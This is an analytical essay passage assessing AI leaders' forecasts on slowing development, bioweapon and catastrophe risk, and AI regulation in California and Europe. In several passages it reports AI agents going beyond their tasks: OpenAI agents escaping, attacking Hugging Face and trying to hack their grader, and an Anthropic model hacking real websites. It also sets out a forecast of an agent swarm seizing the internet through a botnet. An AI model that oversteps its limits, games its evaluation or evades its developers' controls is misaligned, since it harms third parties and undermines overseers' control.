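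Companies have changed some of their procedures since then. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused training it considered inessential, according to 北京商报. On September 28 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. In November it let in four outside assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These are real commitments of staff and access, but a company could make all of them and still build its next model just as quickly.

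Progress has shown little sign of slowing so far. On September 21, a day after the agent's escape, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, partly to help with alignment. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index. Bogaart and colleagues note that its score was above the pre-Astra trend. Anthropic may have done much of the work on that model before September, so a slowdown might not show up until the models of 2027.

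Altman's definition of pacing makes this difficult to check. He said progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and nobody can see how fast OpenAI would otherwise have gone. The forecasts about export controls have the same defect.

Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states, or projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. By that reasoning, China limits how far American companies can slow down together. Berkowitz saw no comparable wish to stop among Chinese developers. Amodei also hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but none of the measurements from 2026 gives America a lead of a year. The lead is three months on Raschka's figures and still only ten on the secret benchmarks. Unless the unreleased models are much further ahead, the time he wants depends on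 an agreement with China, which he considers the hardest step. His rule may be too strict, since developers who learn from the leaders' models would also slow down if the leaders did, though nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that use perplexity as a shared metric (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. OpenAI has decided to publish how its own scores have changed over time, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If every leading company did so, outsiders could see whether a company's models improved more slowly after it promised to slow down. The proposal doesn't yet set the level at which a company would have to stop and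 prove that its safeguards work, and each company will have an interest in a level that its rivals reach first.

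## What leaders have predicted about the dangers of their own systems

Whether AI companies need to slow down depends largely on when a danger will arrive and when developers will be able to control it. Warnings of danger can help or hurt a company, so a leader's interests can bias a forecast of when the danger will arrive in either direction. Forecasts of when developers will be able to control it nearly always lean towards optimism, because a developer who expected the danger to come first would have to explain why it was still building. The main exception is a safety team asking for more staff or computers, which benefits from saying that the problem is far from solved.

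### Biological weapons in two to three years

The best-known warning with a time frame from a company leader is in Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), given to a Senate subcommittee on July 25. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether language models could supply the specialized knowledge, unavailable on Google or in textbooks, that a biological attack requires. The models of the time could do so only "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if developers did not install appropriate guardrails. Many more people would then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

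The window for Amodei's forecast runs from July 2025 to July 2026. The lack of a large AI-assisted attack in that year doesn't refute the forecast, because he was predicting what AI could do without guardrails, and companies did install them.

A laboratory trial came closer to testing the forecast. In the summer of 2025, at the start of the forecast period, the nonprofit Active Site randomly divided 153 novices into two groups and gave them eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks similar to those involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 5.2 percent of the group with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without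 it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The group with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps.

In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Novices evidently need more than good answers from a model to succeed in laboratory work.

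The trial is evidence against the early end of Amodei's window, but weaker evidence against the late end, because the models of July 2026 were much stronger. It also provides little evidence about people who already have some training. In a 2026 Anthropic test with 33 doctoral-level biologists, those using its models scored 0.64 on a planning exercise and those with only the internet scored 0.37, although none of the plans was fully workable.

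Experts with no AI company to promote also expected too much of the models. Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would finish the core tasks. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecast for the group with AI was 27 percent, about five times the true figure. The virologists' median was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. These outsiders had underestimated how fast models would improve on tests, but they overestimated how much those models would help a beginner. If Amodei made the same mistake, his interests need not have caused it.

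Those interests were mixed anyway, so a scorer recording their direction in advance would have had to enter zero. He was asking Congress to require safety tests, for which Anthropic was better prepared than most companies. But he also told the senators that strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown" in AI development and that this might be necessary, which a young company seeking investors had little reason to volunteer. That remark is somewhat at odds with his later view that slowing down made little sense in 2023, though he could reply that accepting a delay to get safety tests is different from seeking one for its own sake.

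### What a precaution proves

In May 2025, two months before the window in Amodei's forecast opened, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They included classifiers, which are programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous content. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove them if it did not. Its policy called for them whenever a model reached a set threshold or the company could not yet show that the model was safely below it, so the release does not establish that the forecast came true slightly early. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July, also without definite evidence that the system could help a novice do severe harm.

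Precautions of this kind show what a company can't rule out. A developer that adds filters whenever it thinks a model has at least a 10 percent chance of being dangerous will add them to some models it thinks are 90 percent likely to be harmless.

Anthropic went further in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company was now acting as though its models could significantly help people trying to make or use chemical or biological weapons, though it still rated the risk as low. It took this position in a risk report, its published assessment of the dangers its models pose. The report covered events up to July 15, ten days before the three-year period in Amodei's forecast ended. Anthropic's position is close to what he had forecast, but the company adopted it under uncertainty.

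Anthropic also said its models had not reached a higher threshold, for weapons of a new kind, but it had rewritten that threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic accepts that its models may provide significant help, so under the old wording it might have had to say they had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), expects any leading company to adjust a threshold that a model has technically crossed if crossing it seems harmless. The new wording may be better, but a company's threshold can be used to test a forecast only if its wording stays the same between the forecast and the result.

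The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate researchers, who may take their business elsewhere. Anthropic's willingness to accept these drawbacks is modest evidence that it believes the danger is real, although the filters are also a sign to customers that the model is powerful.

Anthropic accidentally ran something like the opposite experiment from May 2025 to April 2026, when a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological filters on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web reports that an automated search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and that all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is mildly reassuring, but paid contractors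 are a poor sample of the people the filters are meant to stop, and most of the conversations were short.

Evidence from ordinary customers is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers in countries the company doesn't serve who disguised their location to use Claude for biology that could serve either medicine or weapons. A 30-day search of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that such researchers badly want American models, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude.

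Amodei's forecast remains unsettled. By July 2026, AI could probably give real help to people with some training, but nobody had shown that it could guide a novice through the whole process.

Amodei's 2023 testimony gave less space to cybersecurity, where he only suspected that similar misuse was possible, but actual misuse has been more visible there. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out largely autonomous attacks. By August 2026, Anthropic reports, every kind of attacker it investigated was working this way, including an activist using stolen access keys. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed many skilled people. The victims lost a great deal of data, but the attacks did not cause the "large-scale destruction" that Amodei had warned about.

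### A warning that came too early

OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 is easier to judge because the company later dropped its precaution. In February it announced the model, which continued whatever text a user gave it, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

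Anyone could then use GPT-2 without restriction, and it did little harm. OpenAI's warning had no deadline, so it can't be scored exactly, but it was years too early. OpenAI first reported disrupting covert influence campaigns that used its models in May 2024, when those models were far more capable than GPT-2. The misuse OpenAI had feared is now common. For example, Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, one company's dating apps used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas that talked with at least 25,000 people.

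OpenAI stood to gain from the publicity in 2019, since it set up a profit-making arm the following month. But Amodei helped create GPT-2, and Alexander describes him as constantly insisting, during his years at OpenAI, that its work was too dangerous to release. If he does tend to raise the alarm early, he began before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests can't explain how the tendency started.

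### The swarm forecast

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. In an essay published on September 12, 2026, Amodei worried that "in 6–12 months" a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under an attacker's control. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast cannot be scored yet because its window runs from March 12 to September 12, 2027.

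If a swarm does that kind of damage before the window closes, he will have been right about the danger and perhaps too cautious about its date. If none does, AI agents may still have been too weak, or strong enough but better behaved than he feared, or kept in check by the precautions he asked for. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of such an attack, so his forecast, read literally, can come true without any damage.

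A warning that prompts precautions can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose one forecaster thinks a disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening in a given year if nobody acts, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent. If nobody acts and no disaster happens, that is slight evidence for the second forecaster, who gave that outcome a 99 percent chance while the first gave it 80 percent. But if companies take precautions that the first forecaster expects to reduce the risk to 5 percent, the two forecasts for a year without a disaster become 95 and 99 percent, and such a year barely distinguishes between them. The record would look almost the same whether the warning had been very valuable or completely unnecessary.

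This makes a failed warning too easy to defend, because a leader can always say that the precautions worked. Critics can always reply that they were never needed. Sometimes there is evidence about the precautions themselves. If a company's monitors had stopped dozens of serious attempts by its agents to spread across the internet, the warning would have much more support than if the monitors had found nothing to stop all year. OpenAI's monitors did catch one agent in September, but it had only managed to reach a public chatbot, which is far less serious than taking over the internet.

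The forecast's claim about capability could be tested safely. Outside assessors could build a sealed copy of a large network and see whether a swarm with its safeguards off can seize most of the machines and keep them despite attempts at repair. Amodei would first have to say what share of the machines the swarm must hold, and for how long. Separately counting how often agents attack targets nobody gave them would show whether the "similar faults" remained. If he published both thresholds before March, his forecast would be much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

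OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August resembles Anthropic's use of biological filters. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It would therefore be a mistake to later count the slowdown as proof that Astra was dangerous.

### When control would be ready

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Its goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant finding a way to ensure that AI far smarter than humans does what humans intend. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then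 use many copies of it to do the rest of the work.

OpenAI called its four-year goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, but it also said it was optimistic that a focused effort could solve the problem. A team can sensibly set a goal that it has only a 20 percent chance of reaching, so missing the goal doesn't prove a forecast wrong. But the public tends to take "in four years" as an estimate, which gives the company most of the benefit of a reassuring forecast without the risk of being proved wrong.

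In an interview soon after the announcement, Leike said that nobody knew how to align a superintelligence and that perhaps no living human could work it out. He described a smaller task, which was to align the next generation of models so that they could help align the generation after that. This is a reasonable research plan, but it is less reassuring than the goal of solving the problem in four years, and many people who heard about that goal never heard his explanation.

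The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, a competitor that gains when people think OpenAI is careless, but he made the criticism while giving up one of the most important safety jobs in the industry.

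The four years end in July 2027. AI now does a substantial share of AI research, roughly as OpenAI hoped, though companies have used it to make models more capable as well as safer. The plan's central goal is not close. OpenAI said in 2023 that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that it was solved. Hubinger, one of the researchers it would have to convince, says his own company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI has also spent part of this autumn dealing with agents that did not stay within their tests.

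In an April 2025 essay on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers hope it will let them find faults, such as a tendency to deceive, that the model's behavior doesn't reveal.

The same essay contained a forecast that was less hopeful than the goal. Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on researchers being able to develop something like a reliable brain scan for advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On these forecasts, the danger could arrive several years before the best tool for inspecting the models, and he said this worried him. The head of a company building such AI has little to gain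 from that admission, so it deserves more weight than the goal.

"By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends, so the deadline is either less than a month or nearly 13 months away. Anthropic is unlikely to meet the earlier deadline. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, still described the company's interpretability investigations as "exploratory". According to Mowshowitz, in August Anthropic defined a misaligned computation partly by what people would think if they fully understood it, perhaps with "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The same report listed meaningful use of interpretability in alignment checks among the safeguards Anthropic still planned to complete.

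Some of this year's most serious problems were discovered in more ordinary ways. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic once ran an evaluation in which its model had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's troubles led it to search its old records. The episode makes it doubtful that Anthropic can now reliably detect most problems by any method, although a tool for examining a model's internal workings can't detect every badly configured test.

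Neither goal has formally failed, and neither company gave a probability of success, without which a failure can't be judged as a forecasting error. OpenAI did better in October 2025, when Altman set a date for an automated research intern and said that the company might totally fail to meet it. Even a rough probability would have been more useful. If Amodei had given the 2027 goal a 30 percent chance of success, listeners would not have mistaken it for a promise and could have compared it with his forecast of when powerful AI would arrive.

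### Probabilities of catastrophe

Many people in AI have estimated the chance that the technology will end in disaster. In September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Alexander collects several estimates from people outside the companies, including former employees. The estimates are harder to compare than they look because they describe different events.

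| Who | Connection to a leading company | Probability | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Hubinger | Works at Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Christiano | Left OpenAI in 2021 | 50% | "Doom" shortly after AI reaches human level |
| Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | About 80% | AI kills everyone |
| Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | 10–50% | AI destroys humanity |
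| 1,580 researchers surveyed in 2024 | Mostly none | At least 10%, according to more than half | Extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power |

Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are well within the range that people without a stake in a company give, so there is no sign here that leaders exaggerate the danger to sell their products. The highest estimates in the table come from people who left their companies. That fits Bengio's view that insiders understate the danger, but worried people are also more likely to leave and to give an interviewer a number. Altman and Hassabis have mostly avoided giving estimates.

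Experts as a whole disagree even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. An insider's estimate of 25 percent can't depend much on secret data when two specialists with access to the same published research differ that much.

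Field also surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI averaged 3.57 among respondents in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. Industry respondents were, if anything, slightly less worried than academics, and both groups were much less worried than safety researchers. The samples were tiny, with 16 percent of respondents working in industry and 9 percent in AI safety. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program.

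The least worried respondents in that survey also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Field thinks clearer explanations would change some minds. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the dangers, so concern may lead to knowledge as well as result from it. The same uncertainty affects Hubinger's estimate, because someone who thought the risk was negligible would probably not have made a career of reducing it.

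No single estimate can be scored for accuracy. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to check Hubinger's estimate, so survival is the only outcome anyone could record. Survival is weak evidence about small probabilities, and ten safe years would barely favor a 1 percent estimate of extinction in that decade over a 10 percent one. They would count more against Kokotajlo's 80 percent, but only if he had set a date. Most of these people are also trying to get companies and governments to act, so survival might mean that they had succeeded.

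Breaking a probability into steps gives people more specific claims to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the risk from new kinds of biological weapons in three stages in its August report. It gave each potential attacker a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop one, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use or accidental release per decade. The highest figures multiply to 1 in 500 for each attacker. For all attackers together, Anthropic treated 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate, and its other estimates went as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates for the first and last stages are too low given the history of state weapons programs and laboratory accidents, and historians could help settle that disagreement without waiting for a catastrophe.

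The accuracy of people's smaller forecasts can also indicate whose judgment about large ones to trust. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters for the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. Among the 15 who had best predicted the results of the laboratory trial, it was 0.18 percent. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning how little AI had helped the novices, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

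The better forecasters were thus slightly less worried, but this difference was much smaller than the disagreement within the whole group. A quarter of the forecasters gave a probability of 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as much. Company leaders have not answered the same questions. If they did, and also predicted the results of the next few trials, readers could weigh their estimates of catastrophe using some evidence of how well they judge biological danger.

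## What leaders have predicted about regulation

The leaders who warn that AI may become dangerous also predict the effects of laws meant to reduce that danger. Most of these forecasts are conditional, for example that companies will leave or progress will slow if a bill passes. They are hard to score because legislators alarmed by a forecast may drop or soften the bill, and then nobody learns what the original would have done.

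### California's vetoed bill

Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could help someone cause mass casualties or a highly damaging cyberattack. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), they would also have needed yearly outside audits and the ability to shut the model down promptly.

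Much of the industry predicted that the bill would drive AI out of the state. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google as saying that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders as saying vague wording could "kill California tech". Meta, which gave its models away, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta expected small businesses that build on free models to suffer.

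A consultancy, Encina Advisors, made the forecast that sounded most like research. Its *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024) concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI-related industries would close or move away. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against the bill, publicized the conclusion in *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes*.

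The study gives many figures for how much California had to lose, but it doesn't estimate how many companies or jobs the state would lose because of the bill, or when. Encina admitted that the loss was difficult to quantify. Some of the figures are also poor. The 111,259 workers in its "AI-related industry" are everyone in a government category for research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, much of which is not AI. Encina also described a rise in capital gains tax from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion as 32 percent, when it is 132 percent, and the Chamber repeated the mistake. Encina relied on Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill, to show that the bill might cover start-ups.

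Encina dated its study August 12, 2024. That same week a committee amended the bill and removed the new state agency that was to oversee developers, so the study described an outdated version. OpenAI wrote its letter on August 21, after the amendments, so the same explanation doesn't apply to it.

Companies also had no clear reason to move out of California. Wiener pointed out that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were, so a company could have escaped it only by giving up its Californian customers. OpenAI's letter raised that possibility, quoting a member of Congress who feared that companies would "simply not release models in California".

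On the day OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and that companies like itself could probably manage the burden. Both companies were based in San Francisco, sold similar products and already had voluntary safety policies of the kind the bill required. Complying would have cost them roughly the same, so their interests can explain only part of the difference between their forecasts. The rest may reflect a sincere disagreement, or Anthropic's reputation for caution, which made supporting a safety law more valuable to it.

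Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so the forecasts about its effects were never tested. Even if he had signed it, the results could have been misleading. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese models overtook them anyway, beginning with DeepSeek's less than four months after the veto. If the bill had become law, this would have seemed to confirm Stoica's forecast.

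Wiener told an audience of founders that people in technology had said "everyone was going to leave" when California passed a privacy law in 2018, and that this did not happen. As the author of SB 1047, he had a reason to remember it that way. Companies do sometimes leave California, but they do so for many reasons. In July 2024 Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, citing a state law about schools and gender identity. The following month he said California should probably pass SB 1047.

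### The law that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that took effect on January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) sets out its terms. The law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and gives most of the duties to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

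The companies decide what goes into their plans. SB 53 doesn't require them to hire auditors or include a way to shut a model down, and Moses notes that no California law sets a standard a model must meet before release.

Predictions about SB 53 were milder than those about SB 1047. In August 2025, while the bill was before the legislature, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the supporters and two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, among the opponents. Three more groups said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. By then legislators had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

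Developers have not left California in large numbers in the law's first year, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Compliance costs are harder to judge because the law doesn't require companies to disclose them, but they are probably small for a developer that had already written a safety plan. The penalties are also small for a company like Anthropic, which was taking in $1 million every eight minutes at its September rate of about $65 billion a year.

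Nobody outside the government can yet count the incident reports, since California doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. That summary may leave out the best-known incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and deception by a model that defeats its developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk.

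The state has pursued OpenAI anyway. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena. He sued on November 16. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices, which is much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and then refused to give details. No court has ruled on this, but if he is right, the state was still trying to find out about dozens of incidents more than ten months after its reporting law took effect.

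None of this settles the argument about SB 1047, because the two bills differ in the parts that opponents said would drive companies away. A company willing to write its own safety plan might still leave to avoid audits and lawsuits. One year is also a short time to relocate, and AI has been growing so fast that a law could have slowed its growth considerably without anyone being able to tell.

SB 53's failures don't show that SB 1047 would have worked either. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Its testing requirements might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that forecast, like OpenAI's, is untested.

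California may yet provide a better test of these predictions. After the attack, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations. The state would set safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which SB 1047 did not attempt.

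OpenAI had already changed its position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53. OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company since its 2024 forecast that stricter rules would drive away engineers, so the change doesn't show that the forecast was insincere. But OpenAI should explain whether it still expects stricter rules to make engineers leave, and if not, what it got wrong.

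### Threats to leave Europe

Altman made a similar forecast about the European Union's AI Act while legislators were still drafting it. In London in May 2023 he told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in Europe. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating there and had no plans to leave.

Taken literally, Altman's first remark can't have been wrong, because he said only what would happen if compliance proved impossible. The EU rewrote the rules for general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024, and OpenAI evidently found them acceptable. It opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. The remark may have helped to soften the law, in which case it worked as a bargaining move, regardless of its value as a forecast.

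In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that companies could sign to show that they were following the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code would throttle the development and release of frontier models there. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, though Google warned that the rules might slow European AI down. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

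Refusing to sign had few consequences for Meta, because the code is voluntary and a company can show in other ways that it obeys the Act. Kaplan's forecast would be easier to take seriously if he had given a number, such as how many months after Americans Europeans would get new models. Google's behavior is more informative than either company's statements. Google evidently thought the rules were harmful but tolerable.

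Some AI products have reached Europe late. OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived less than three months after its American release, and Apple's AI features took about six months. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. The following month, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited this decision to argue that companies might really leave California over SB 1047.

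But these delays are poor evidence about the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Apple blamed a European competition law, and Meta's main dispute was with privacy regulators. A company can also make its own forecast of withdrawal come true, so anyone scoring the forecast has to check what competitors did under the same laws. OpenAI offered Europeans a multimodal model in May 2024, and Mistral released one in September. Privacy law did not prevent Meta from doing the same, although Meta may have had more to fear from that law because it wanted to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

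The Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining the makers of general-purpose models in August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Stricter rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due at the same time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months because, it said, the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The proposed delay gives some support to people who had called the law impractical, but it also means that predictions about the most expensive part of the Act can't be tested yet.

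### Fifty different laws

The companies' main argument against state laws is that there will be too many of them. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then in state legislatures might become law. It asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace industry "tangled in state-by-state regulations". In 2024, OpenAI had argued that federal rules, unlike a patchwork of state laws, would keep the United States ahead of China.

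A count of bills is a poor measure of this risk, because most bills never pass and many AI bills deal with matters unrelated to training frontier models, such as faked images. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on frontier models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's.

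Differing laws are most harmful when a company can't obey them all at once. California allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, but a developer can satisfy both by reporting everything within 72 hours. It must then follow the stricter rule and duplicate some paperwork. Two laws would conflict if, for example, one required a company to publish test results that the other required it to keep secret. The three laws could still diverge, especially if California adopts its new recommendations and the others don't.

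The larger forecast, that such laws would cost the United States its lead, has no date or measure. By some measures, China was closer to the United States in 2026 than in 2025, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were catching up before SB 53 took effect. To blame state laws, a company would have to show that they had delayed a particular American model, and by how long.

OpenAI's argument has also depended on Congress passing a federal law, which would remove the need for state laws. But in November 2026 Newsom was still complaining that Washington had left regulation to the companies. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. If it defeats them and Congress passes nothing, companies will avoid a patchwork of state laws but face almost no rules. OpenAI didn't ask for that outcome, but it would gain from it in the short run, so its preference for federal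 rules is weaker evidence of good faith than it would be if a federal law were close.

### What supporters predicted

Supporters of regulation have the opposite incentive, to make a law sound cheap and effective. In a July 2024 letter setting out its conditions for supporting SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) described the kind of law it thought would work. Companies would write and publish their own safety plans, and the state would punish them for lying about the plans but not for what the plans contained. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic predicted that good practices would "emerge from this process over time". It thought a state agency that prescribed safety measures might be wrong about what worked.

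SB 53 adopted the first half of this design, so it is a partial test. Anthropic had predicted in its August letter that transparency would let the public hold companies to their plans and would encourage a "race to the top". But it had also warned that transparency alone might let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

The warning has proved more accurate than the prediction. Moses thinks that companies consistently underestimate threats in their reports and leave out important incidents. The law's reporting period also begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic, for instance, learned of its models' attacks on real websites only when it searched its old logs.

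In August 2024, Anthropic forecast that serious misuse of AI might come in as little as one to three years, and it doubted that Congress would act in time. The largely autonomous cyberattacks of 2025 fit the first forecast, though the case of biological weapons is unsettled. The doubt about Congress has been right so far, with nine months of the three-year window left. It also supported the conclusion Anthropic wanted, that California should act, just as OpenAI's confidence in Congress supported the conclusion that California should not.

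Amodei's belief in the race to the top complicates his case for regulation. In his November 2026 essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If the effect were that reliable, there would be little need for laws. Yet Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that some companies still had no safety plan and others had been vague about theirs. Amodei can answer that competition improves companies that care what recruits think, and that the rest need a law.

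Whether Anthropic's preferred rules burden its rivals more than Anthropic itself depends on the rival. Some critics called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* predicted that the bill would give the largest companies an unfair advantage over start-ups. But Google, Meta and OpenAI fought the bill, which would be surprising if it favored them. The bill's $100 million threshold and SB 53's $500 million threshold also exempt most start-ups from the heaviest duties.

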